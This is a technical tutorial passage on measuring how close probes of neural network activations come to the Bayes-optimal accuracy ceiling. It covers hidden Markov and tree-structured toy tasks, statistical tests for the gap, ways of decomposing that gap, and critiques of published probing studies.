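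The squared errors are close, at 0.072 for the old forecast and 0.066 for the posterior that includes the latest token, although the accuracies are 66.6% and 86.5%. A posterior over a hidden state is usually more concentrated after that state's own token arrives, so it varies more between sequences, which allows larger squared errors. Squared errors are comparable across targets only after dividing by each target's variance, as R² does.

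### Belief propagation on a tree

In a tree, each hidden symbol produces several others instead of one successor. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generate sequences this way in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. A root symbol from an alphabet of four produces a pair of children according to fixed probabilities, each child produces its own pair, and after four generations there are 16 visible symbols, the leaves. The 15 hidden symbols above them, including the root, have 4^15, or about a billion, possible combinations.

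Belief propagation infers the hidden symbols without listing these combinations. Each node passes its parent a message, which contains the likelihood of all the leaves below that node for every symbol the node could be. A visible leaf has a message of 1 for its actual symbol and 0 for the others. A node with children l and r has the message

m(a) = Σ_{b,c} M(b, c|a) m_l(b) m_r(c),

where M(b, c|a) is the probability that symbol a produces the pair b, c. At the root, one multiplies the message by the prior and normalises to get the posterior. The ceiling for the root label is then the average of the largest posterior, as before.

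Inferring a hidden symbol lower down, or a leaf the experimenter has masked, also requires messages from the top. The message to a left child combines the prior, the evidence from elsewhere in the tree and the message from its right sibling. The computation for the upward and downward passes grows linearly with the number of nodes. The same method applies to hidden Markov models, whose hidden states form a chain. In the three-symbol example, the factors 0.74, 0.8 and 0.74 for the middle state were the messages from its left neighbour, its own symbol and its right neighbour.

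Garnier-Brun and colleagues assign each of the four parent symbols four of the 16 possible pairs of children, with no overlap, so any pair identifies its parent. One can therefore reconstruct the whole tree from the leaves, and the ceiling for the root is 100%.

A filtering parameter, k, unrelated to filtering in a hidden Markov model, can remove part of the tree's structure. At k = 0 the tree is complete. At higher values, the symbols in generation k depend directly on the root and are otherwise independent, although each keeps the probabilities it had in the full tree. Below that generation the tree grows normally. At k = 2, for example, there are four blocks of four leaves, linked only through the root. At k = 4 all 16 leaves are independent given the root, and the posterior is a product of likelihoods, as for coin tosses. For any k above zero, the leaves no longer determine the root,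 so the ceiling for predicting the root falls below 100%.

### Transformers that match exact inference on trees

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers with four layers, one attention head per layer and 128-dimensional activations. Some learned to predict the root from labelled sequences, and others to predict one masked leaf. Even exact inference sometimes gets the masked leaf wrong, because the tree generates its symbols at random.

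With enough data, the networks approached the accuracy of belief propagation on both tasks at every level of filtering. They learned the root in around ten passes through the data and the masked leaves in around a thousand. Their probabilities also came close to the exact posteriors, even though the training labels were single symbols. When k is above zero, these labels don't give the posterior for an individual sequence, so the networks had to learn the uncertainty from many examples.

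Matching the ceiling does not show how a network reaches it. A stricter test is to change the data and check whether the network makes the same mistakes as an exact method that keeps the old assumptions. A network trained on complete trees and tested on filtered ones had the same accuracy as belief propagation that wrongly assumed a complete tree. Networks trained on filtered trees and tested on complete ones also matched belief propagation that assumed the training process. These accuracies are below the ceiling for the test data, so the comparison needs two calculations, one assuming the training process and one assuming the test process.

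### Why a single token has a lower ceiling for its ancestors

To find out at which layer a probe can decode each hidden symbol, the researchers froze a network trained on masked leaves from complete trees and trained a separate probe for every combination of layer and ancestor level. Each probe was a neural network with 64 hidden units that received a single token's activation and was trained on 16,384 labelled sequences. Accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level of the probed layer and fell above it. A probe could therefore identify a token's parent after one layer, its grandparent after two, and so on.

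This pattern arises because activations differ in which inputs they can depend on. Before any attention, a token's activation depends only on its own symbol and position, so the ceiling for an ancestor is the average of its largest posterior probability given that single leaf. To compute this with belief propagation, one sets the messages from all other leaves to 1 for every symbol, which treats those leaves as unobserved. For a partly mixed activation, one also includes the actual messages from the leaves whose information has reached it.

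A simple set of production rules makes the steps visible. Number the symbols 0 to 3, and let each parent equal the sum of its two children, less 4 if the sum is above 3. Parent a produces the pair (a, 0) with probability 0.7 and each of its three other pairs with probability 0.1. All roots are equally frequent. The leftmost child then copies its parent with probability 0.7. These are the ceilings for the ancestors of the leftmost leaf, given the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 leaves:

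| Visible leaves | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 70.0% | 52.0% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 52.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two leaves determine their parent, but determining the grandparent requires both parents, and therefore all four leaves. In general, an ancestor m generations above the highest symbol that can be reconstructed has a ceiling of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6^m. The ceiling also depends on which leaf is observed. Under these rules, the second leaf is 0 with probability 0.7 whatever its parent is, so observing it alone leaves the ceiling for the parent at chance, 25%.

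The real production probabilities would give different percentages, but the jump to 100% occurs at the same block sizes. However, a single attention layer can already combine all 16 tokens, so based on the network's connections alone, the ceiling is 100% for every ancestor from the first layer on. The lower figures apply only to the extent that the attention weights exclude the rest of the block. The average weights show attention spreading from neighbouring pairs to larger blocks, but they are rarely exactly zero, so the steps explain the probe results but don't strictly bound them.

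A powerful probe could reconstruct the ancestors itself. Garnier-Brun and colleagues argue that the probes at all layers had the same training data, so the probe's power can't explain the differences between layers. They also trained probes on only the first and last tokens and tested them on all 16. Accuracy fell somewhat, but the progression through the layers remained.

Networks trained on filtered trees are another example of how a network may drop available information. The researchers tested them on complete trees, where the 16 leaves determine every ancestor, so the ceiling is 100% at every level. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover only the ancestors within the blocks that the network had seen in training, which for k = 2 were the parents and grandparents of the leaves. Higher ancestors had no role in the process the network was trained on.

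### Comparing a network's outputs with the exact posterior

One can also compare a network's own predictions with the exact ones, without training a probe. Agarwal and colleagues call tasks that allow this "Bayesian wind tunnels". In their hidden Markov task, every sequence comes from a new five-state model described in its opening tokens, and they compare the entropy of the network's predictions with that of the exact ones. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an average error of 0.000075 bits over 20 positions, the length used in training. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 positions and 0.0288 at 50. A network of similar size without attention or recurrence was off by about 0.4 bits at every length.

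Networks that perform similarly at the training length can differ on longer sequences. A transformer with attention disabled in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits over 20 positions, but the error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the gradual decline in the full transformer's performance as evidence that it learned a general updating rule.

However, different predictions can have the same entropy. After heads-heads-tails in the two-coin example, the exact probability of another head is 0.58. A network that predicted 0.42 would have an entropy error of zero even though it favoured tails. The paper therefore also reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra loss from using the network's probabilities instead of the exact ones. In this example, the divergence is 0.075 bits.

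For the hidden Markov task, the paper gives an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These figures cannot both be right, because Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence in nats, which is 0.0074 here. Even without the factor of one half in the definition of total variation, the limit would be 0.015. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the network predicts the current hidden state or the next symbol, which have different exact answers.

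A comparison between architectures on the same task gives the transformer a much larger error of 0.049 bits. Mamba, which updates a fixed-size memory instead of using attention, had an error of 0.024 bits. Yet a linear probe on Mamba's final layer explained only 40% of the variance in the exact posterior's entropy. The entropy is a function of the input, so the ceiling for R² is 1. A linear probe may miss it even if the network represents the posterior well, because entropy is not a linear function of the posterior.

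Feder and Urbanke compare losses, which avoids the problem with entropy. If the test sequences come from the training process, a network's average extra loss over the exact Bayesian predictor equals the expected KL divergence between their forecasts, which is zero only if the forecasts agree. If the researcher fixes some parameters of the test process, the network can have a lower loss than the Bayesian predictor, since that predictor is optimal only on average over the prior.

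In the hardest task, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden coordinates, one with two values and one with eight. The coordinates follow separate Markov chains, and the assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. The exact predictor is given this general design but has to infer the assignment. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was 0.0378 bits per token above that of a predictor with the true parameters. Two eight-layer transformers came close, at 0.0402 and 0.0397 bits.

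Two-layer transformers trained on less data had losses of 0.1430 and 0.1335 bits on the same scale. These are close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that treats the labels as ordinary symbols and ignores the pairs. A researcher who used that simpler predictor as the reference would conclude that two layers were nearly enough, even though the models had mostly failed to find the hidden structure.

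Feder and Urbanke also tested whether networks err in the same way as exact inference would under the training assumptions. They trained transformers on 64 labels with a fixed assignment to pairs, then shuffled the labels. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor, which still assumed the old assignment, had an excess loss of 2.299 bits, and the transformer had 2.309. As with the mismatched trees, such close agreement on unfamiliar data is harder to explain if the network learned a rule that only happens to work in training. But they caution that similar losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior.

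### Hidden Markov inference in pre-trained models

Language models trained on ordinary text have a harder task because they must infer the parameters of an unfamiliar hidden Markov model from the sequence itself. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* tests 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 four-state settings. As the sequence gets longer, their predictions generally approach those of the forward algorithm with the true parameters. On short sequences, even an ideal predictor without those parameters would be less accurate than the forward algorithm. A probe trained on thousands of sequences from one hidden Markov model can learn the parameters from its training data, so the forward algorithm gives the right ceiling for the probe.

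The study probes the 28-layer model Qwen-3-1.7B for the exact posterior over hidden states. Before fitting each probe, it reduces the activations to the directions in which they vary most. For a three-state process, nine directions were enough for a high R² in some early and late layers. With 243 directions, the probe recovered the posterior almost perfectly from the second layer on.

The researchers then replaced activations with those from another sequence to see whether the model's predictions would change accordingly. In a setting with noisy symbols and slowly changing states, this failed in the first three layers, even when they replaced the entire activation at the latest position and even though the probe's R² was already high in those layers. The replacements worked in later layers. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the posterior was also easy to recover, but none of the replacements had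 the expected effect and the model's predictions were suboptimal.

According to the study, language models approximate the forward algorithm with statistics from a limited window of recent symbols. Comparing probe accuracy with the ceiling can rarely rule this out on its own. In the two-state model at the start of this section, a network that kept only the last five symbols could support a probe accuracy of 83.06%. A sixth symbol would add 0.05 percentage points, so a researcher would need more than half a million test sequences to bring the standard error of the probe's accuracy down to that difference.

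## Training the probe and measuring the gap

The gap is the ceiling minus the probe's accuracy on the same distribution. Some of it may come from the network, which can discard the evidence or store it in a form that is hard to read. The rest comes from the probe, which may be too simple or have too little training data. A careful procedure keeps the probe's contribution small and lets us estimate what remains.

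### The training protocol

1. Freeze the network, and fix the layer, the position, the label and the label frequencies.
2. Draw new inputs from the generating process, run the network on them, and save the activations with each input's label and exact posterior.
3. Divide the inputs into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
4. Choose one or more probe families, such as linear probes and neural networks with one hidden layer.
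5. Fit the probes on the training set, and use the validation set to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights and the time to stop training.
6. Run the chosen probe and the optimal rule once on the test set, and save the guesses of both and the probe's probabilities.

If the data include activations from several positions of one sequence, all of them have to go into the same set, either training or test. Activations from neighboring positions in a 500-toss string resemble each other, so if they were split between the two sets, a flexible probe could match a test activation to its string in the training set and predict that string's coin. Its test score might then exceed the ceiling.

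Probes usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe assigns to the true label. When the process is known, the exact posterior can replace the drawn label as the training target. After heads-heads-tails, the target would be the probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 instead of the one coin that was drawn. The best possible probe is the same with either target, but the exact posterior is less noisy, so the probe needs fewer examples.

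No probe family is best for all activations. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) compared linear and neural network probes on 28 language tasks. A linear probe was enough for random representations, while representations from the language model BERT sometimes needed a neural network probe. Even linear probes could overfit. Researchers comparing several layers should therefore tune the probe separately for each layer.

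The validation criterion used to select a probe can matter as much as the probe family. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* tested this with a known generator whose labels depended only on an image classifier's confidence, so signals from inside the classifier could add no information about the labels. Yet a neural network probe appeared to benefit from those signals in 50 of 120 comparisons when the researchers kept the version with the best validation accuracy. The number fell to zero when they kept the version with the lowest validation cross-entropy from the same training runs.

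The cause was a badly trained baseline, the probe without the extra signals. Selecting its checkpoint by validation accuracy gave one from epoch 18 on average, while selecting by cross-entropy gave one from epoch 56. On new data, the earlier checkpoint's cross-entropy was 0.0264 nats above the generator's (a nat is 1.44 bits), while the later one's was 0.0007 nats above. Someone who measured the gap with the earlier checkpoint would have blamed the activations for an error in the probe's training. This mistake is easy to make because the neural network classifier in scikit-learn, a popular software library, selects by validation accuracy when early stopping is on.

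### A paired confidence interval

Each test input gets a score of 1 if only the optimal rule classifies it correctly, −1 if only the probe does, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the gap between the optimal rule's accuracy and the probe's. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 s/√N on either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of test inputs.

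A probe that follows the majority of the first three tosses scores 78.4% on five-toss strings. It disagrees with the optimal rule when the last two tosses overturn that majority, which happens on 13.2% of strings. These strings are all three-to-two splits, where the optimal rule is right 70% of the time. In a test set of 10,000 strings, only the optimal rule should be right on about 926, and only the probe on about 397. The estimated gap is then 5.3 points, with an interval of ±0.7 points.

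Using the same inputs helps because chance variation in the test set affects both classifiers' scores similarly. If coin A happens to land mostly tails in many of the test strings, both scores fall and the difference hardly changes. The optimal rule's score on the test set is therefore a better reference than the exact ceiling, even though the ceiling has no sampling error.

Using the exact posteriors narrows the interval further. Each disagreement on a three-to-two split then counts as 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, whichever coin the experimenter tossed, and each agreement counts as zero. The table compares four ways of measuring the gap. The last column gives the number of inputs needed for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, if the gap is one point and all disagreements are on three-to-two splits.

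| Method | Interval for the 5.3-point gap, 10,000 strings | Inputs for a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets for the two classifiers | ±1.1 | 22,000 each |
| Exact ceiling minus the probe's score | ±0.8 | 11,200 |
| Both classifiers on the same inputs | ±0.7 | 2,000 |
| Same inputs, scored with exact posteriors | ±0.3 | 300 |

The required number of inputs is 7.85 s²/gap². When both classifiers receive the same inputs, s² is the disagreement rate minus the squared gap, so a one-point gap requires about 78,500 times the disagreement rate. At the table's rate of 2.5%, that is about 2,000 inputs. If the classifiers disagreed on 10% of inputs, mostly nearly tied ones, it would be about 7,800.

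With exact posteriors, a single disagreement between the probe and the optimal rule on an untied input proves that the gap is above zero, because the optimal rule always picks the label with the highest posterior. The interval is then needed only to estimate how large the gap is.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test to compare two probes, and the test works equally well for comparing a probe with the optimal rule. If only the first classifier is right on b inputs and only the second is right on c, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). Zhu and colleagues write b and c as proportions, so their result must be multiplied by the number of test inputs. A one-point gap on 2,000 strings would typically mean that only the optimal rule is right on 35 strings and only the probe is right on 15. The statistic is then 8.0, well above the 5% threshold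 of 3.84.

Zhu and colleagues use simulation to check whether the dataset sizes they recommend are large enough. They repeatedly sample from the test data and count how often the difference is significant, aiming for at least 80%. A researcher who knows the generating process can plan the size of a test set the same way, but draw a new test set for each simulation.

These intervals apply to one fitted probe. Another training sample would produce a different probe with a different gap, so it is best to fit probes on several training samples and report the spread in the gap. If the test set contains several positions from each sequence, the interval calculation should treat the sequence as the unit, since errors within a sequence tend to occur together.

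### Three sources of the gap

Let C_x be the ceiling for the visible inputs and C_h the best accuracy of any classifier that reads the activations. Let C_V be the best accuracy of any probe in the chosen family V, and a the accuracy of the fitted probe. The gap is then

C_x − a = (C_x − C_h) + (C_h − C_V) + (C_V − a).

The term C_x − C_h is *missing information*, evidence in the input that is absent from the activations. The term C_h − C_V is *unreachable information*, evidence in the activations that no probe in the family can use. The term C_V − a is *estimation error*, which comes mostly from a limited training set but also from imperfect optimization. None of the three can be negative, because the activations are a function of the input, the family is a subset of all classifiers, and the fitted probe is a member of the family.

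Estimation error is the easiest to measure, because one can draw more training data and plot the probe's score against the size of the training set. If doubling the training set no longer improves the score, little estimation error remains. For a linear probe with many more training examples than weights, the excess cross-entropy is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so doubling n roughly halves the excess. If the cross-entropy is 0.72 bits with 10,000 examples and 0.70 with 20,000, it should approach 0.68 as n grows.

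Another check is to replace the activations with the logarithms of the exact posteriors, padded with random numbers so that the probe has the same number of weights to fit. A linear probe can compute the optimal answer from these inputs, so any shortfall from the ceiling is estimation error. If the shortfall remains large with plenty of data, the labels or the training code probably contain a mistake.

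Zhu and colleagues instead try to bound the estimation error in advance. For a finite family of |F| probes, they use a bound on accuracy of

√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, with 65,536 examples and δ = 10⁻⁸, they get 3.9 percentage points. However, they take the number of possible probes to be 2³² × 4,097. A probe with 4,097 weights, each with 2³² possible values, can take (2³²)^4,097 forms, which raises the bound to 167 percentage points. A bound above 100 points rules out nothing, so the learning curve is the better guide.

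Richer probes help separate information that a linear probe can't reach from information that is missing from the activations. Suppose a linear probe scores 78.4% on the five-toss strings and levels off at 79.0% with more data, while a neural network probe on the same activations reaches 82.5%. The linear probe's estimation error is 0.6 points. At least 3.5 points are unreachable for linear probes, because the neural network extracts that evidence from the same activations. At most 1.2 points, the remaining gap to the Bayes-optimal accuracy, are missing. A better probe could lower that bound but never raise it, so probes alone cannot prove that information is missing.

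Training the same family of probes on the raw inputs as well shows whether the network has made the evidence easier or harder for them to read. For the two coins, a linear probe on the five tosses can reach 83.7%, because a majority vote is a linear rule. If it reaches only 79.0% on the activations, the network has made the evidence harder to read. The opposite can happen with the two sources that differ only in whether a pair of tosses matches, where the probe can do better on the activations than on the raw inputs.

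When there are few inputs, one can calculate the missing information by running all of them through the network and checking which ones have identical activations. If the network ignored the last two tosses, the 32 strings would produce only eight distinct vectors, C_h would be 78.4%, and missing information would account for the entire 5.3-point gap. But if all 32 vectors are different, even slightly, a lookup table can map each one back to its string and give the optimal answer, so C_h is 83.7% and no information is missing.

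### When activations determine the input

A serious objection to reading the gap as a measure of what the network has lost is that a network loses no information if it gives every input different activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is the normal case. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so they consider it vanishingly unlikely that two sentences have exactly the same representation. They conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language, not about the network.

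*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this assumption for transformers that read from left to right. A function is injective, or one-to-one, if different inputs always give different outputs. The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is positive. A random initialization therefore gives the two prompts different activations with probability one, and the paper shows that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

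Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which form about five billion pairs. In every model they tested, no pair had last-token activations closer together than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. They then reconstructed prompts from activations with an algorithm called SIPIT. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the observed activations at the first position, then does the same for the second token, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

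The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real activations have limited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions, but its measure of how well a model separates the most similar prompts could shrink substantially with longer contexts and aggressive quantization (storing the network's numbers with fewer bits). Nikolaou and colleagues found larger minimum distances after quantizing the weights, so the two studies disagree about quantization's effect. A transformer can come arbitrarily close to discarding a toss without violating the theorem. If the fifth toss changes the activations by only 0.00001, the information is present in principle, but a small amount of noise would erase it.

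As the objection shows, a gap alone is not evidence of missing information. In their own experiments, Pimentel and colleagues used neural network probes for parts of speech to compare BERT's representation of a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for the word alone. Under their assumption, BERT's representation can't contain less information than the fixed vector. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set.

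But a gap can still measure something about the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from the example of encrypted military messages. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. The theory therefore defines information relative to a family V of predictors. For a label k and activations h, let H_V(k|h) be the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(k) the lowest it can achieve without the activations. The usable information is

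I_V(h → k) = H_V(k) − H_V(k|h).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains all possible functions, and is limited to what a linear probe can extract when V contains only linear probes. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information but low usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next.

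SIPIT shows why the family matters. It runs the language model itself on candidate prompts and needs the activations at every position of a layer, whereas a probe usually reads one position with a simple function. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last activation to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accepts their theorem but notes that the difficulty is in computing the answer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) goes further and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a practical way to invert it.

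For a one-to-one network, the gap is therefore the sum of unreachable information and estimation error. If the learning curve has leveled off, the remaining gap is the accuracy that the chosen probe family loses because of how the network stores the evidence. This loss depends on the family, so a researcher has to state which one was used and ideally give results for more than one. Pimentel and colleagues point out that simplicity is hard to define, since a neural network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. The gap doesn't show whether the network itself uses its activations in the same way as the probe.

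Very flexible probes also make the result less informative. With five tosses and enough training data, a probe can memorize the best answer for each of the 32 activation vectors. It would reach 83.7% even on an untrained network, as long as the vectors differ. With 25 tosses there are 33.6 million strings, so the probe has to find a pattern that holds for strings outside its training data.

### Points, shares, efficiency and bits

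For the five-toss probe at 78.4%, the gap is 83.7 − 78.4 = 5.3 percentage points. One can also express the result as a share of the achievable accuracy above chance:

(78.4 − 50) / (83.7 − 50) = 84%.

Researchers who study perception often use ideal-observer efficiency, the squared ratio of an observer's d′ ("d-prime") to the optimal rule's. An observer's d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between two normal distributions that the optimal rule would tell apart with the observed accuracy. For two equally frequent labels and a classifier that is equally accurate on both, d′ = 2Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The probe has a d′ of 1.57 and the optimal rule has 1.96, so the probe's efficiency is (1.57/1.96)² ≈ 0.64. The ratio is squared because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so an efficiency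 of 0.64 means that the optimal rule could match the probe with 64% of the measurements.

The fourth measure uses the probe's probabilities instead of its guesses. The conditional entropy of the coin after five tosses is 0.553 bits, and no probe can have a lower expected cross-entropy. The probe's shortfall is its expected cross-entropy minus 0.553 bits. Pimentel and colleagues also split cross-entropy into the true conditional entropy and the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the correct ones. They could not separate the two terms for English text, but when the process is known, we can calculate the conditional entropy and subtract it.

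The table applies all four measures to probes that use different parts of the evidence and give correct probabilities for the part they use.

| Evidence used | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share above chance | Efficiency | Shortfall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss | 70.0% | 13.7 | 59% | 0.29 | 0.328 |
| Three tosses | 78.4% | 5.3 | 84% | 0.64 | 0.141 |
| Four tosses | 78.4% | 5.3 | 84% | 0.64 | 0.066 |
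| Majority of five tosses, without the count | 83.7% | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.088 |

The gap in points is easy to understand but doesn't account for the difficulty of the task. With a ceiling of 56%, a gap of 5.3 points would mean that the probe was barely better than guessing. The share above chance corrects for this but becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to chance. If the ceiling is 51.9%, an error of one point in the probe's accuracy changes the share by more than 50 points. A share of 84% can also sound more impressive than it is, since a probe that uses a single toss already has a share of 59%. If we measure from the single-toss accuracy of 70% instead of from chance, the share is (78.4 − 70)/(83.7 − 70) = 61%.

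Efficiency can be read as the fraction of the evidence that a probe uses, but this reading is exact only if the evidence is normally distributed. The three-toss probe uses three fifths of the tosses and has an efficiency of 0.64, which is close, but the four-toss probe uses four fifths and has the same efficiency. Efficiency is also of little use when the ceiling is 100%, because the optimal d′ is then infinite and any probe that makes mistakes has an efficiency of zero. The formula applies only when there are two labels.

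Only the shortfall in bits distinguishes the three-toss probe from the four-toss probe, because the fourth toss makes the probabilities more accurate but never improves the best guess. Measuring in bits can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. The probe that records only the majority always makes the best guess, yet its shortfall in bits is larger than that of the four-toss probe, because it gives a five-to-zero string the same probability as a three-to-two string.

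The drawback of cross-entropy is its severe penalty for overconfidence. Suppose the three-toss probe always gives its guess a probability of 0.99. Its accuracy is still 78.4%, but its cross-entropy is 1.45 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would have if it always output 0.5. A reader who saw only this figure might conclude that the activations contain no information about the coin. Rescaling the probe's scores by a single factor, chosen on the validation set, can correct much of the overconfidence.

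Measuring in bits can also show which inputs a probe handles well. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise usable information, the gain on a single input compared with a predictor that ignores it. If a probe gives A a probability of 0.70 after heads-heads-tails, the gain is log₂(0.70/0.50) = 0.49 bits when the coin is A and log₂(0.30/0.50) = −0.74 bits when it is B. Even the optimal rule gets negative values on some individual strings, so it makes sense to average over many strings of the same kind before concluding that the probe is at fault.

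A good report gives the probe's accuracy, the ceiling, the chance level and the paired interval. Readers can use these to calculate the gap, the share and, for two labels, the efficiency. The report also has to give the cross-entropy and the exact conditional entropy, because accuracy doesn't determine them.

### Bayes-ID and learned-ID

In *Bridging the Data Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a gap of this kind to study an image generator. The generator learns how one domain, such as product photographs, relates to another, such as clipart. It can then produce clipart of a new kind of object given only photographs of it. An encoder first compresses a set of examples into a short vector, and the generator can produce the right object only if that vector still identifies it.

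Photographs have no known likelihood, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the system on artificial data. Each of the 64 "objects" in the test set was a mixture of four two-dimensional normal distributions, so chance is 1.6%. "Bayes-ID" is the accuracy of identifying the object using the exact likelihoods, and "Learned-ID" is the accuracy of choosing the object whose typical encoder vector is nearest. The separation in the table is the distance between objects as a multiple of the original distance. The shares above chance were calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

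| Separation | Bayes-ID | Learned-ID | Gap in points | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40.0% | 7.3% | 32.7 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 95.3% | 32.5% | 62.8 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 70.8% | 29.2 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 83.9% | 16.1 | 84% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 87.4% | 12.6 | 87% |
| 1.50 | 100% | 91.4% | 8.6 | 91% |

The gap is about 30 points at separations of both 0.10 and 0.50, although the encoder vectors support only 15% of the achievable accuracy at 0.10 and 70% at 0.50. At a separation of zero, where all objects are identical, the probe and the Bayes-optimal classifier both had an accuracy of 1.6%, as expected.

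Jiang and colleagues then asked which of the two accuracies better predicts whether the generator benefits from the right examples. They measured the benefit as how much the generated distribution improved when the system received examples of the correct object instead of a wrong one. Across 42 conditions, the benefit had a rank correlation of 0.98 with learned-ID and 0.89 with Bayes-ID. In the 24 conditions where Bayes-ID was above 99%, the correlation with learned-ID was still 0.97. The information that a simple rule could read from the encoder therefore predicted the benefit better than the information in the data did.

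But greater separation also makes the wrong object a worse substitute for the right one, so the benefit would probably grow with separation even if the encoder did not improve. Jiang and colleagues treat these correlations as descriptive, not causal.

The gap also doesn't measure how much information the encoder lost, because choosing the nearest typical vector is a fixed rule with no weights that could learn to ignore irrelevant directions. At a separation of 0.25, a trained linear or neural network probe might identify far more than 32.5% of the objects from the same vectors. If it did, the 62.8-point gap would be largely due to the nearest-vector rule failing to use information that the vectors still contain.

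## What a probe at, below or above the ceiling shows

A probe at the ceiling is as accurate as any classifier could be. This does not establish that the activations contain the full posterior, that they do so because of training, or that the network uses it. A probe can fall below the ceiling for several reasons, which further measurements can often distinguish. A probe clearly above the ceiling points to an error in the experiment.

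### The right guesses without the posterior

Suppose each string has two tosses and a network's activations record only the first. A probe on these activations can still reach the two-toss ceiling of 70%, because the second toss never changes the best guess. The first toss carries only 1 − H₂(0.3) = 0.12 bits of information about the coin. With both tosses, 58% of strings have two identical results, which give the more probable coin a posterior of 0.845. The other 42% leave the coins equally probable. The remaining uncertainty is 0.58 × H₂(0.845) + 0.42 × 1 = 0.78 bits, so the two tosses together carry 0.22 bits. A probe can therefore reach the ceiling even though the activations have lost almost half of the information about the coin.

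To detect the loss, one can compare the probe's probabilities with the exact posteriors for each string:

| String | Exact posterior for coin A | Best estimate from the first toss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| Heads, tails | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Tails, heads | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tails, tails | 0.155 | 0.30 |

The probe's cross-entropy is 0.88 bits, 0.10 above the minimum, and its probabilities account for 58% of the variance in the exact posterior. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* notes that probability estimates that lead to the same guesses have the same accuracy.

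Checking the probe's calibration would not reveal the problem. Exactly 70% of the strings to which the probe assigns 0.70 come from coin A, because 0.70 is the correct average over heads-heads and heads-tails. A more direct test is to train another probe to tell those two strings apart. If it does no better than chance with plenty of training data, this type of probe probably can't decode the second toss from the activations.

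### Untrained networks and short histories

A probe can match the posteriors perfectly even if the network never learned to compute them, because the probe can compute them itself from activations that merely preserve the input. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* tested for this with four-state, six-symbol hidden Markov models. The transition probabilities were the same in all of them, but the states' symbol distributions overlapped to different degrees, which made the states easy, moderately hard or very hard to identify. For each level of difficulty, the study trained five two-layer transformers until their loss on new sequences was within about 0.02 nats per token of the exact Bayesian predictor's.

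Linear probes recovered the exact posteriors with an R² of 0.925 in the easy setting, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one. Separate probes for the hidden state came within a percentage point of the ceiling. The table compares the posterior probes with the same probe on an untrained transformer and with a control that uses no network and predicts the posterior from the last four tokens. Posterior error is the average KL divergence from the exact posterior, so lower is better.

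| Setting | State ceiling | State probe | Posterior error, trained | Posterior error, untrained | Posterior error, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.7% | 55.1% | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 51.7% | 51.2% | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

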